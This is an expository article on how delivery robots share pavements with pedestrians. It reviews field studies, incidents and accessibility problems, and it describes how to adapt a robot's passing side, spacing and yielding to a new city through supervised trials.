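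Starship's robots serve American campuses and British towns such as Milton Keynes, Leeds and Sunderland. Coco and Serve Robotics run robots in Chicago, and Serve also operates in West Hollywood, California. Delivery totals don't measure courtesy, because a delivery counts as successful if the food arrives, no matter how many people had to step aside for the robot.

### Tracing an incident to a recording site

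An investigator can't trace a robot's rudeness to a recording site without knowing which data trained it, and accounts of robots in public use tend to leave that out. Gehrke and colleagues mention that Starship's robots use machine learning, cameras and other sensors, but not where the training data came from. When Coco explained a pavement blockage in Chicago, it described a routing fault and didn't mention data. If a robot cuts in front of a student in Arizona, an outsider therefore can't tell whether it copied people recorded on another campus, followed an engineer's rule, or obeyed a remote operator.

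City rules can also prevent recording on a street. *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) reports that San José did not allow the robots in its 2021 pilot to record anything. The ban protected passers-by, but it also kept the operator from using the encounters to teach its robots how people there behave.

Tracing a robot's behavior to its source is much easier when developers publish the details, as they did for the apartment robot in Japan's Woven City. Shiba and colleagues trained part of its person detector on an hour of recordings from an office. They wrote the keep-left rule by hand, as a map of lanes along the corridors. If the robot kept left in a building where people keep right, an engineer would know to change the map, not the detector.

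### Who gave way in Flagstaff

The most detailed counts come from Northern Arizona University in Flagstaff, where Starship introduced 30 robots in March 2019. In a study funded by the US Department of Transportation, Gehrke and colleagues filmed ten busy spots on campus over five days in autumn 2021. They reviewed 187 hours of video from mealtimes and breaks between classes.

They measured post-encroachment time, the number of seconds between one party leaving the place where two paths cross and the other arriving there. They kept encounters of 5 seconds or less and left out people who approached a robot on purpose. They called an encounter dangerous if the time was 1.5 seconds or less, and moderate if it was up to 3 seconds. Of the 201 encounters, 169 involved pedestrians, and 38 of these were dangerous. In 12 of the dangerous encounters the time was zero, meaning either that the robot and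 the person collided or that part of the person's body was directly above the low robot.

An average of about four robots passed each spot every 15 minutes. If the ten cameras recorded equal amounts of video, about 3,000 robots went by, so roughly one pass in 18 led to a close encounter with a pedestrian.

Two-thirds of the pedestrians in these encounters did something to avoid the robot.

| Who reached the crossing point first | Pedestrian avoided the robot | Pedestrian did nothing |
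|---|---|---|
| Robot | 57 of 95 (60%) | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 56 of 74 (76%) | 18 |
| Either | 113 of 169 (67%) | 56 |

Nearly all of them (105 of 113) swerved. When a robot got there first and the encounter was dangerous, half the pedestrians did nothing. Gehrke and colleagues suggest that these people had not noticed the robot, saw it already avoiding them, or judged that it would miss them.

The study has no separate table of the robots' manoeuvres, but subtracting the people's manoeuvres from the combined totals for people and robots gives a rough estimate. The robots seem to have stopped, slowed or turned in about 60% of encounters, including those with cyclists. When a robot arrived second, it came to a complete stop at least half the time. The estimate conflicts with a remark by Gehrke and colleagues that robots arriving first in the closer encounters were more likely to swerve than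 to do nothing.

If the estimate is right, people and robots acted to avoid each other about equally often, people by walking around and robots by braking. This suits a student on a wide path much better than a wheelchair user, because somebody still has to go around the robot after it has braked.

Post-encroachment time measures danger and is often a poor measure of courtesy. A robot that waits for someone to pass and sets off a second later gets a dangerous score, even though it gave way. If a robot blocks someone's way and the person turns back, their paths never cross, so the encounter isn't counted.

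Gehrke and colleagues also surveyed people on the campus, using videos of a pedestrian or cyclist evading a robot. Frequent users of robot delivery tended to be more comfortable with these encounters, while people who had previously changed their path because of a robot were less comfortable. An operator that surveys only its customers will therefore probably overestimate how comfortable pedestrians are with its robots.

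### Counts from city streets and online videos

In autumn 2021, graduate students in San José, California, watched Kiwibot delivery robots for nine hours downtown and three hours at a shopping mall. The robots often stopped and started again for no apparent reason. People would stop too, look at the robot, then walk around it or change direction. Alexander reports that robots went around people far less often.

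The mall accounted for almost 40% of the tallied events in a quarter of the total observation time, or nearly twice as many per hour as downtown. It was more crowded and had more families with small children. Yet the most common reaction in both places was taking pictures, and the second most common was getting in the robot's way, by accident or on purpose. Crowding seems to have had more effect on how often people and robots interacted than on what people did.

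Kiwibot also ran a pilot in Pittsburgh in the second half of 2021. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, observed it for 25 hours over 16 sessions and saw no collisions or near collisions. They took detailed notes on encounters but did not count how often robots or pedestrians gave way. They attributed the safety record to quiet routes and to the robots stopping and waiting whenever someone came close.

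The two pilots come close to comparing one company's robots in two cities. San José had several close calls and observers saw none in Pittsburgh, but the routes, the crowds and the observers' methods all differed. The contrast is a site effect only in the broad sense that any of these differences could explain it, and it isn't evidence about how courteous Californians are.

One encounter in Pittsburgh shows how a robot can inconvenience people without coming near them. A woman stopped to photograph a robot, her two dogs barked and lunged at it, and she took them into the street, away from it. A cyclist had to swerve around her, and two people behind her slowed down. The distance between the robot and the nearest person would reflect almost none of this disruption.

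Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, recorded 25 encounters with Serve's robots in West Hollywood. Eleven people veered, two of them by more than 3 metres, five stopped or slowed, and nine carried on as before. Sixteen people (64%) therefore changed their movement, but the sample is small and the 95% interval runs from about 45 to 80%. Marohn elsewhere describes 64% of people as continuing without significant adjustment, which is inconsistent with these counts.

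Online videos cover more places but are less representative. Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024) collected 117 TikTok videos of six makes of robot for *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*. In 20 cases people changed their path to make way for a robot, and in eight they stopped for it. One person stepped into the roadway and two onto a lawn. In nine of the 28 cases, the person making way was also filming and may have behaved differently for the camera.

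The videos also overrepresent strange events, because Yu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "delivery robot" with "lost" or "why", and people rarely post a video of a robot passing without trouble. The numbers therefore show which kinds of encounter happen, but not how often each kind happens.

| Study | Robots and place | Material | Who made way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehrke and colleagues | Starship, Flagstaff campus | 169 close encounters with pedestrians | 113 pedestrians took avoiding action; robots perhaps about as often |
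| Marohn | Serve, West Hollywood | 25 encounters | 16 people veered, stopped or slowed |
| Yu and colleagues | Six makes, mostly in the United States | 117 videos | 28 cases of people making way |
| Alexander | Kiwibot, San José and a nearby mall | 12 hours | Usually people, far less often the robot |
| Weinberg and colleagues | Kiwibot, Pittsburgh | 25 hours | Not counted; robots stopped and waited |

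The 67% figure from Flagstaff is not directly comparable with the 64% from West Hollywood, because it covers only encounters in which two paths crossed within 5 seconds. Neither figure is the share of all passers-by who have to move for a robot, which can be much lower where people have plenty of space. On open ground in the PeRoI recordings, people avoided the robot in only a quarter to a third of the tracks near it.

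All four places are in the United States, as were most of the robots in the videos. Someone building a robot for Asian pavements, where people may keep left and crowds are often denser, can copy the method of these studies but can't rely on their figures.

### Failures of manners and other faults

Around the start of September 2026, several Coco robots blocked a pavement in Chicago, and a runner filmed them. The video spread widely as residents complained of pavement traffic jams, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral*. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco blamed "a sidewalk deployment error". Several robots had changed route at once while leaving their station for the day. Coco apologised and said it had cleared the robots within minutes, corrected the routing and added safeguards.

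If that account is right, the cause was unrelated to how the robots predict or treat pedestrians. In *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, McClure (2026) attributes many problems to robots that do not understand the rules of the road or pavement. This explains some incidents, but others have different causes and need different fixes.

| Event | Likely fault | Would recordings of local pedestrians help? |
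|---|---|---|
| Coco robots cluster on a Chicago pavement | Routing of the fleet | No |
| A Coco robot and a Serve robot hit bus shelters in Chicago earlier in 2026 | Detecting or steering around a fixed object | No |
| A robot drives past police tape into a crime scene | Recognising a closed area | Hardly |
| A woman on a mobility scooter has to find a way around a robot | Manners | Yes, if they include people on scooters |
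| Robots stop and start without visible cause in San José | Unclear: excessive caution, false detections or a slow connection | Only if the cause is a poor forecast of people |

The cause of a blockage makes no difference to a person who cannot get past, but it matters to the builder, who could spend months collecting local tracks without preventing another cluster. A fault can also put robots in a situation that tests their courtesy. Coco's statement does not cover whether each robot left room for people to get by once the robots had bunched up.

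The dispute in Chicago began before the video. Living Streets reports that robots are banned from a large part of the city after residents campaigned against them, alleging that they clogged pavements and injured people. It also lists a 2021 ban in Toronto over access for disabled people, and robot collisions with a man on a mobility scooter in Los Angeles and a dog in Bristol. Living Streets opposes the robots and has collected cases that support its position, so its list cannot show how common such events are.

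In Britain, Living Streets called for a national ban on delivery robots in October 2026, as they spread to London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). In Sheffield, people damaged Starship's robots, and Starship responded that its pilot there had ended on schedule, according to iXBT.com's *Убирайтесь с нашей улицы* (2026). Operators mostly defend the robots on grounds other than courtesy. According to Living Streets, they argue that robots replace car and van trips, deliver faster and give more accurate arrival times. These claims, even if true, don't settle who should step aside on a narrow pavement.

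### When a stopped robot is the obstacle

Weinberg and colleagues interviewed a woman in a wheelchair who had just met a robot on a pedestrian crossing in Pittsburgh. She gave it 5 out of 5 for safety. She said the robot stops before it reaches you and stays there until you have moved.

That rule works when the person has somewhere to go. If the robot stops on the only dropped kerb, the short ramp between pavement and road, and waits for a wheelchair user on the road to move, both are stuck. Living Streets reports a similar case at the University of Pittsburgh, which banned delivery robots after one blocked a student from the only dropped kerb. Weinberg and colleagues also mention a robot that blocked a kerb ramp during an earlier pilot in the city.

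Where a robot stops can matter as much as whether it stops. The Kiwibot is about 0.45 metres wide. On a pavement 1.5 metres wide, it would leave 0.53 metres on either side if it stopped in the middle, but 1.05 metres on one side if it stopped against a wall. A wheelchair that needs 0.9 metres could pass only in the second case. The robot would count as having yielded in both cases, with the same collision record.

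In one of the TikTok videos, an elderly woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and work out how to get around a robot, while a man nearby stepped into the road. Some commenters thought the robot should have given way to her, but another asked whether she couldn't give way herself.

These are single cases, and the field studies contain few others. Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw disabled people during the pilot and did no direct research with them. They do report what members of the Pittsburgh City-County Task Force on Disabilities told city officials about electric scooters. The operator had up to an hour to move a scooter that blocked the pavement, so a wheelchair user who couldn't get past could have to wait that long. A robot's time limit for clearing the way should be set in seconds.

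The evidence on blind pedestrians is weaker still, because neither the four field studies nor the study of online videos counts encounters with them. Living Streets' *My pavements are not for sale* cites polling in which four in five Britons said that delivery robots could cause problems for blind and disabled pedestrians. These answers reflect public expectations, and most respondents were presumably neither blind nor disabled.

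Gehrke and colleagues note that the Flagstaff robots are less than two feet (0.6 metres) tall and chirp when they are close to someone. The researchers warn that the chirp may come too late for people who move faster than a pedestrian, such as some wheelchair users. A blind person can tell from the chirp roughly where the robot is, but not whether it has stopped or which side is free. An operator could test this before a pilot by asking blind volunteers to point to the side on which they would pass.

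The people Alexander interviewed in San José were also mainly concerned that robots would block routes disabled people need. None had seen or heard of this happening. That is reassuring about a small pilot, but a fleet has many more chances to block the one ramp somebody depends on.

### Moving aside early in an apartment corridor

Woven City's robot avoids the problem of stopped robots by making room for people before they have to ask. Shiba and colleagues tested this behavior before putting the robot into service, so their participants had agreed to take part and encountered it in an uncrowded corridor. Residents who pass the robot every day may come to judge it differently.

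The 8-metre distance came from their ten-person pilot study, in which a researcher secretly controlled the robot. The robot moved aside when it was 6, 8 or 10 metres from the participant. Participants found 6 metres uncomfortably close, and some found 10 metres confusing, presumably because the robot moved too early for them to connect the movement with themselves. When the robot drove along the side of the corridor from the start, some participants were anxious because they could not tell whether it would suddenly change position. Seeing the robot move aside seems to be part of what reassures people.

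Six metres felt close because of the robot's speed. The distance between robot and person shrinks by about 5 metres while the finished system moves aside, so starting at 8 metres leaves about 3 metres between them, whereas starting at 6 metres would leave about 1 metre.

The figure of 8 metres applies to a slow robot, which travels at 0.4 metres per second and moves sideways at no more than 0.2. It needs 2.4 seconds to shift 0.48 metres sideways, and in that time the robot and a person walking towards it at 1.3 metres per second together cover about 4 metres. If the robot travelled at 1.8 metres per second, like the Flagstaff fleet, they would cover more than 7 metres. To finish with 3 metres left between them, the faster robot would have to start moving aside when the person was more than 10 metres away, and on a busy street somebody else will usually be in between.

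The corridor's width also matters. Shiba and colleagues planned for corridors at least 1.6 metres wide, and the robot is 0.65 metres wide. At that minimum, the robot leaves 0.95 metres for people to pass if it stops right against the wall, but only 0.48 metres on each side if it stops in the middle. That is barely enough for a person to walk through, which may be why stopping in the middle did so badly in the pilot study.

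### Does constant yielding invite obstruction?

If a robot always stops for people, anyone can hold it up without consequence, so some people may do it for fun. The Pittsburgh notes contain examples. A mother and four children surrounded a robot that had stopped in front of them, and she needed more than a minute to get the children to walk on. On another day, two boys pushed a robot that was standing by a wall, then ran to a second one, which stopped. They stood in its way and talked to it until a Kiwibot employee came over. In both cases, stopping made the robot easier to inspect, and the people around it blocked the pavement for others.

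Adults also step in front of robots deliberately to test them. Yu and colleagues found six people who did this, one of them pretending to tie a shoelace. In San José, getting in the robot's way was the second most common reaction, although this included people who blocked it by accident while taking pictures.

None of these studies compared its robot with one that yielded less. Children might gather around any small machine with eyes on its screen, and the robots were a novelty in both cities. The worst treatment in Pittsburgh also went well beyond delaying a robot. The city's record of 17 incidents includes seven people who kicked a robot and three who tipped one over or threw it into a skip. It is not clear that a robot that didn't stop for people would have been treated better.

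People usually helped robots in difficulty. In the videos, passers-by helped 13 of the 14 robots that could not continue by themselves. In San José, nine robots got stuck and three tipped over in nine hours, and bystanders freed or righted every one. This deference also burdens the public, who do unpaid work for the operator. Construction workers in San José, for example, went out of their way to free a robot from wires on their site.

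Too much yielding can also confuse people who mean well. Yu and colleagues found that robots at road crossings often yielded to everyone else and waited until there were no cars at all. In one video, three of five drivers stopped for a robot that gave no sign that it was going to cross. In another, a driver reversed to make room for a robot. A pedestrian at a crossing asked a waiting robot whether it was waiting for them to move. The robots had no way to accept or decline the right of way these people offered.

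The evidence for firmness is thinner. Weinberg and colleagues describe an experiment in Delft, in the Netherlands, in which researchers drove a robot by remote control and had it ignore people. Pedestrians got out of its way, or stopped to watch and photograph it. This shows that people will adapt to a pushy robot, at least while it is new, but not that they accept it, because they would also step aside just to avoid a collision. In the online survey that Shiba and colleagues cite, viewers gave their lowest ratings for politeness and trust to a robot that passed people fast.

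People seem to respond better to a robot that asks for room than to one that takes it. Shiba and colleagues also cite an indoor experiment in which a robot used several kinds of signal to get a person to move when its way was blocked. People reacted to it more favourably than to versions without such signals. In Pittsburgh, a robot caught in a grate sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME", and a woman on the phone walked straight over and freed it with her foot. When the screen then thanked her, she stopped to take a picture. But requests don't work for everyone. A blind person can't read the screen, a siren may frighten people off, and a wheelchair user may have nowhere to go, so in these cases the robot has to move instead.

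A robot could also drive away from people who bother it. Weinberg and colleagues mention earlier research on robots that escape abusive people by heading towards others, whose presence may calm the situation. They doubt this would work on a narrow pavement, where the robot has little room to turn and a sudden escape could get in somebody else's way.

Moving aside early is better supported than stopping or pushing through. For a robot already face to face with somebody, a builder could limit how long it waits. After a few seconds without progress, the robot would back up or pull in to the side with more room behind it, leaving the wider gap free. On a dropped kerb or in a doorway, it would do this at once. Children could still chase the robot, but they could no longer make it block other people's way by standing in front of it. People in Ann Arbor cooperated less with the smaller robot, which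 is another reason to test such a rule on the actual machine, since people may hold up a knee-high robot but not one that weighs 200 kilograms.

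## Moving a robot to a new place

A robot whose manners suit one city can annoy people in another, and its operator should find out before they complain. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the new walkway and compare it with the old one on passing side, spacing, walking speed and who gives way.
2. Find out which part of the robot holds each habit that has to change.
3. Make the cheapest change that reaches that part.
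4. Run a supervised trial with real passers-by.
5. Stop the trial if the robot crosses limits that the operator set beforehand.

The comparison has to cover the hours when the robot will work. Thakkar, Mangalam and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Human Trajectory Prediction via Latent Corridors*, point out that people's movements at a single spot can change within minutes. A campus, for example, is quiet during classes and chaotic in the ten minutes between them.

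### Finding the part that holds a habit

The habit is easy to find if engineers programmed it explicitly. Shiba and colleagues describe an earlier planner that penalizes passing people on one side more than on the other, so swapping the two penalties switches the side on which the robot passes.

If no record shows which part of a robot makes it move right to pass pedestrians, an engineer can find out by replacing its predictor. The engineer shows the robot a simulated person approaching head-on, then repeats the test with a predictor that assumes everybody walks straight ahead. The habit is in the planner if the robot still moves right, and came from the predictor if the preference disappears.

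A policy that turns laser scans directly into steering has no separate parts to replace, but an engineer can still switch the side it keeps to without retraining it. The software mirrors each scan left to right, runs the policy and swaps left and right in the steering command. A robot that kept right then keeps left and overtakes on the opposite side. Mirroring can't change how close the robot comes to people or when it yields, because it preserves distances and timing.

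### Five kinds of change

| Change | Local data needed | Main risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a rule or parameter | Enough head-on meetings to find the passing side | Other habits shift too, or stay wrong | Simulation and demonstrations on a real robot |
| Retrain the predictor on local tracks | From a minute to several days of tracks | Too little data makes forecasts worse | Recorded pedestrians, with no robot acting on the forecasts |
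| Add local demonstrations | Probably hours of driving or walking | The robot copies the demonstrator's habits | A test with simulated demonstrations, not local ones |
| Give the model the place as an input | Labelled recordings from several places | The label stands for something else, such as the type of robot | Tests with habits, not places, as inputs |
| Adjust during use | Hours of encounters, or the first moments of each one | The robot practises on passers-by | Virtual pedestrians, and 90 people in a laboratory hallway |

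The easiest way to adapt a robot to a new place is to change a parameter. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner trained with four settings, for distance, passing side, yielding and respect for groups. An operator can set each anywhere from −1 to +1 without retraining. In 500 simulated scenes, turning the passing setting from one end to the other moved the robot's bias from +0.76 to −0.71, where +1 means that it always keeps right and −1 that it always keeps left. Setting it only halfway towards each end gave nearly the same results, +0.74 and −0.68, so the setting mostly determines which side the robot favours and gives little control over how strongly.

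The settings also affect each other. Maximum distance alone produced a rightward bias of +0.23, although no side had been specified. When Schaible and colleagues combined maximum distance with keep-left and assertive yielding, the leftward bias shrank to −0.25. An operator who changes one setting should therefore measure all four habits again. The simulated walkers ignored the robot, so the figures don't show how people would respond.

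For robots that take written instructions in countries where people keep left, *VLM-Social-Nav* (2024) suggests changing "right" to "left" in "Move to the right when passing by a person". This takes seconds, but the robot needs to be tested again, as it does after any change of prompt.

Retraining a predictor for a new place may take little data. Thakkar and colleagues froze most of a predictor and trained a small add-on for each scene, which increased the parameter count by less than 0.1%. Forecasts began to improve after the system had recorded two people for 30 seconds. On recordings of real pedestrians, average displacement error fell by up to 16.4% in two research datasets and up to 26.8% in webcam footage. An operator can keep one add-on for the morning rush and another for the weekend, and can still use the original model at the old site. However, each add-on is tied to one fixed camera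 view, so the method suits a camera mounted overhead better than one on a moving robot. The add-on may also learn mostly where people go, such as down a new subway entrance, rather than how they pass each other.

Ordinary fine-tuning needs more data. In the test by Fujii and colleagues where fine-tuning on a tenth of the local data made forecasts worse, using a fifth made them about 3% better than the unadapted model's. A builder can't know that threshold in advance, so they should check the forecasts on days left out of the training. *RealTraj* (2024) reduces the labelling work by fine-tuning on people's positions alone, without marking which positions belong to the same person. The builder still needs some complete tracks to measure which side people pass on.

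There is less evidence on adding demonstrations. *SONG* (2026) fine-tuned a camera-based navigation model on about 2,000 simulated trajectories. On a real four-legged robot, the model then succeeded more often with one or two people walking nearby. The demonstrations came from another planner, so the model could not learn local manners from them. A builder could get local material by filming a walk through the new site, since the method of Wang and colleagues turns ordinary walking videos into practice scenes.

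Marpally and colleagues plan to give a model the place as an input but have not yet done so. *SoGuDiff* already takes four related settings as inputs. These settings describe habits instead of naming places, so an operator can choose them for a city where nobody has recorded data.

### Adjusting during use

In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) let a robot keep learning after its main training. Their base policy turns random numbers into movements and can produce several good movements for the same situation, such as passing on either side. They froze this policy and trained a second, smaller one to choose the numbers it receives. The robot therefore explores movements that the base policy has already learned to produce, instead of trying arbitrary ones near people.

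In simulation, the robot learned keep-left and keep-right rules over 5,000 runs. The success rates of two of the three rival methods fell substantially during training, at least for a time, while the success rate of the robot's method barely fell when it was learning to keep right. But each run covers 8 metres at no more than 1 metre per second, so 5,000 runs would take at least 11 hours of continuous encounters. The tests on a physical robot used virtual pedestrians. The designers wrote the local side into the reward, so the robot did not discover it.

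A robot can instead adjust within a single encounter. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared five robot controllers in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a 2-metre-wide laboratory hallway in Ann Arbor while a robot came the other way at 0.33 metres per second. The passing side counted as settled once the predicted gap between robot and person stayed above 0.8 metres.

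| What the robot does | Side settled before passing | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces the side that is emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Predicts the person's side and signals the other | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Signals a side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Signals nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Signals only its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

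People settled on a side to pass on about a second earlier when the robot signalled one, and they rated it as more competent when it also adapted to them. In a second study, another 45 people listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. They still settled on a side earlier with the two adaptive controllers than with the one without signals, but did not rate the adaptive controllers clearly higher. This is the best evidence here for any of the five changes because real people walked towards a real robot, but it covers only one person at a time.

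### From a campus to a station

Suppose a robot moves from a campus where people pass on the right in 90% of head-on meetings to a crowded station where they pass on the left in 60%. The station figure is invented, but ACME shows a similar contrast. People clearly keep right in Michigan, and they have a weaker tendency to keep left in Singapore and at the Tokyo museum.

The table shows how often the robot would choose the wrong side if the other person did not adapt to it. In the last row, the robot watches for the person's first sideways movement and interprets it correctly 80% of the time.

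| Robot's rule | Wrong side on the campus | Wrong side at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep right | 10% | 60% |
| Always keep left | 90% | 40% |
| Choose at random in the local proportions | 18% | 48% |
| Follow the person's first sideways movement | 20% | 20% |

Switching the side the robot keeps to helps at the station, but the robot is still wrong four times as often as it was on the campus. Having it keep left only as often as pedestrians there do is even worse than having it always keep left. The convention is a better guide than the robot's reading of the person on the campus but a poorer one at the station, so the engineer has to reverse the side and also give the convention less weight.

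Close following in lanes, which was common at ACME's crowded Asian sites, causes a separate problem. A robot in a lane has few head-on meetings, and the person in front may hide anyone coming the other way until it is too late for the robot to watch for a sideways movement. A sidestep can also take the robot into the next lane. Joining a lane going its way matters more, and the route planner makes that decision.

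The robot's campus spacing will also be wrong. Suppose the lane moves at 0.8 metres per second with 1 metre between people's centres, and the robot tries to keep 2 metres. Somebody steps into the gap, the robot drops back a metre to restore the 2 metres, and everyone behind loses 1.25 seconds. If this happens six times on the way through the station, each of them loses 7.5 seconds, even though the robot yielded every time.

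Shortening the distance to 1 metre would fix this, but would leave only half a metre between bodies if the robot and the person each have a radius of 0.25 metres. At 0.8 metres per second, a robot that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 0.45 metres to stop. The half-metre gap is just enough in a steady lane, but too small behind someone whose cane or suitcase extends backwards. Behind such people, the robot should keep the longer distance and accept the delay.

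The operator would therefore first reverse and weaken the robot's side preference, shorten its following distance and set a speed limit, and choose a route that joins the right lane. Retraining the predictor can wait until the operator has tracks from the rush hour.

### The trial and its limits

The robot's log is a poor measure of how well the trial is going. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions as 600 invented people, then turned the answers into simulated walkers. When they put 202 of these walkers under deadline pressure and changed nothing else, the ranking of two robot controllers reversed in 22% of comparisons based on pedestrians' average delay, but only 9% of those based on the robot's travel time.

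Hurried walkers lost less time with two of the controllers and more with the third, which pulls aside early and waits. A robot that seemed considerate on a relaxed campus could therefore hold people up at a station. These walkers don't represent any city or culture, but the result is a good reason to measure how much the robot delays people during the trial.

In the simulation, the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians waited about four times as long as the average, so they bore about 40% of the total delay. An operator who allows an average delay of half a second should expect that tenth to wait about 2 seconds, and should set a limit for them too.

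The trial can start in quiet hours, with an attendant who can stop the robot from a distance. The numbers below are examples.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The robot touches somebody | End the trial |
| A person with a wheelchair, cane or walking frame has to turn back or leave their path | Stop until the cause is known |
| The most delayed tenth lose more than 2 seconds on average in any hour | Return to quieter hours |
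| The robot chooses the wrong side in more than 15 of 50 head-on meetings | Restore the previous setting |

If the meetings are independent, the last limit would stop a robot that is wrong 40% of the time in about 90% of trials, and would wrongly stop one that is wrong 20% of the time in about 3% of trials.

### Whether the robot should copy local habits

The main argument for copying local conventions is that it makes a robot predictable. Schaible and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred robots with explicit, predictable conventions and felt safer when the robots followed them. Copying should also reduce conflicts, since a robot that keeps to the usual side is more often out of people's way.

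In the Ann Arbor hallway, the robot and the person used the customary side in 81% of meetings when the robot signalled only its destination and in 76% when it signalled nothing, but they settled on that side very late. When the robot signalled a random side, they used the customary side in only 51% of meetings but settled on a side much earlier. In a hallway with a clear view, an early signal seems to matter more than the customary side. At a blind corner there is no time to signal, so the custom is still useful as a default that the robot abandons once the person shows another preference.

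One objection to copying the majority is that its habits can be inconsiderate. If commuters walk half a metre behind a man with a walking frame, a robot that copies them will crowd him too. Tan and colleagues suggest that robots should impose less slowing and detouring on people with mobility needs, though their simulation did not include the size of wheelchairs or frames.

This objection is strong against copying local distances and yielding, but weak against copying the side on which people pass, because neither side is more considerate in itself. A builder can adopt the local side and still set a minimum distance for the people who need the most room. The robot should also make exceptions to the local side, such as going around a blind person who is following a handrail or tactile paving on the "wrong" side.

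A second objection is that people treat robots differently from how they treat each other. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether robots should move through public spaces as humans do. In the hallway, people did between 77% and 91% of the avoiding. *Walking with Robots* (2026) adds that no single distance is right everywhere, and that a person in a narrow passage may welcome a robot close by on one side but not on the other.

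The practical approach is to start with recordings of pedestrians and later replace them with recordings of people meeting the robot. The new recordings show what people do, which may differ from what they want. If people jump aside because the robot frightens them, a robot that learns from those recordings will plan paths that depend on people jumping aside. The operator therefore also has to ask people how they want the robot to behave.

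The third objection is that fitting robots to "contact-tolerant" and "contact-averse" cultures, as Nguyen and colleagues imagine, would make them keep the same distance from everyone in a country, including visitors and people who dislike being crowded. *Socially Integrated Navigation* (2024) instead proposes that a robot should have a basic understanding of social norms but adapt its behaviour to the individual it meets.

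Behaviour also varies too much within one city for a national label to be reliable. People in the hallway did most of the avoiding. At the same university, people who built towers beside a robot did none on average, although the two experiments scored avoidance slightly differently. The task probably explains more of this difference than culture does.

A robot still needs a default setting before it has observed anyone. This can be based on measurements from the walkway, without reference to nationality. Once the robot observes a person, it should adapt to how they move. Guessing their preferences from their face or clothes would bring the stereotype back in a form that is harder to check.
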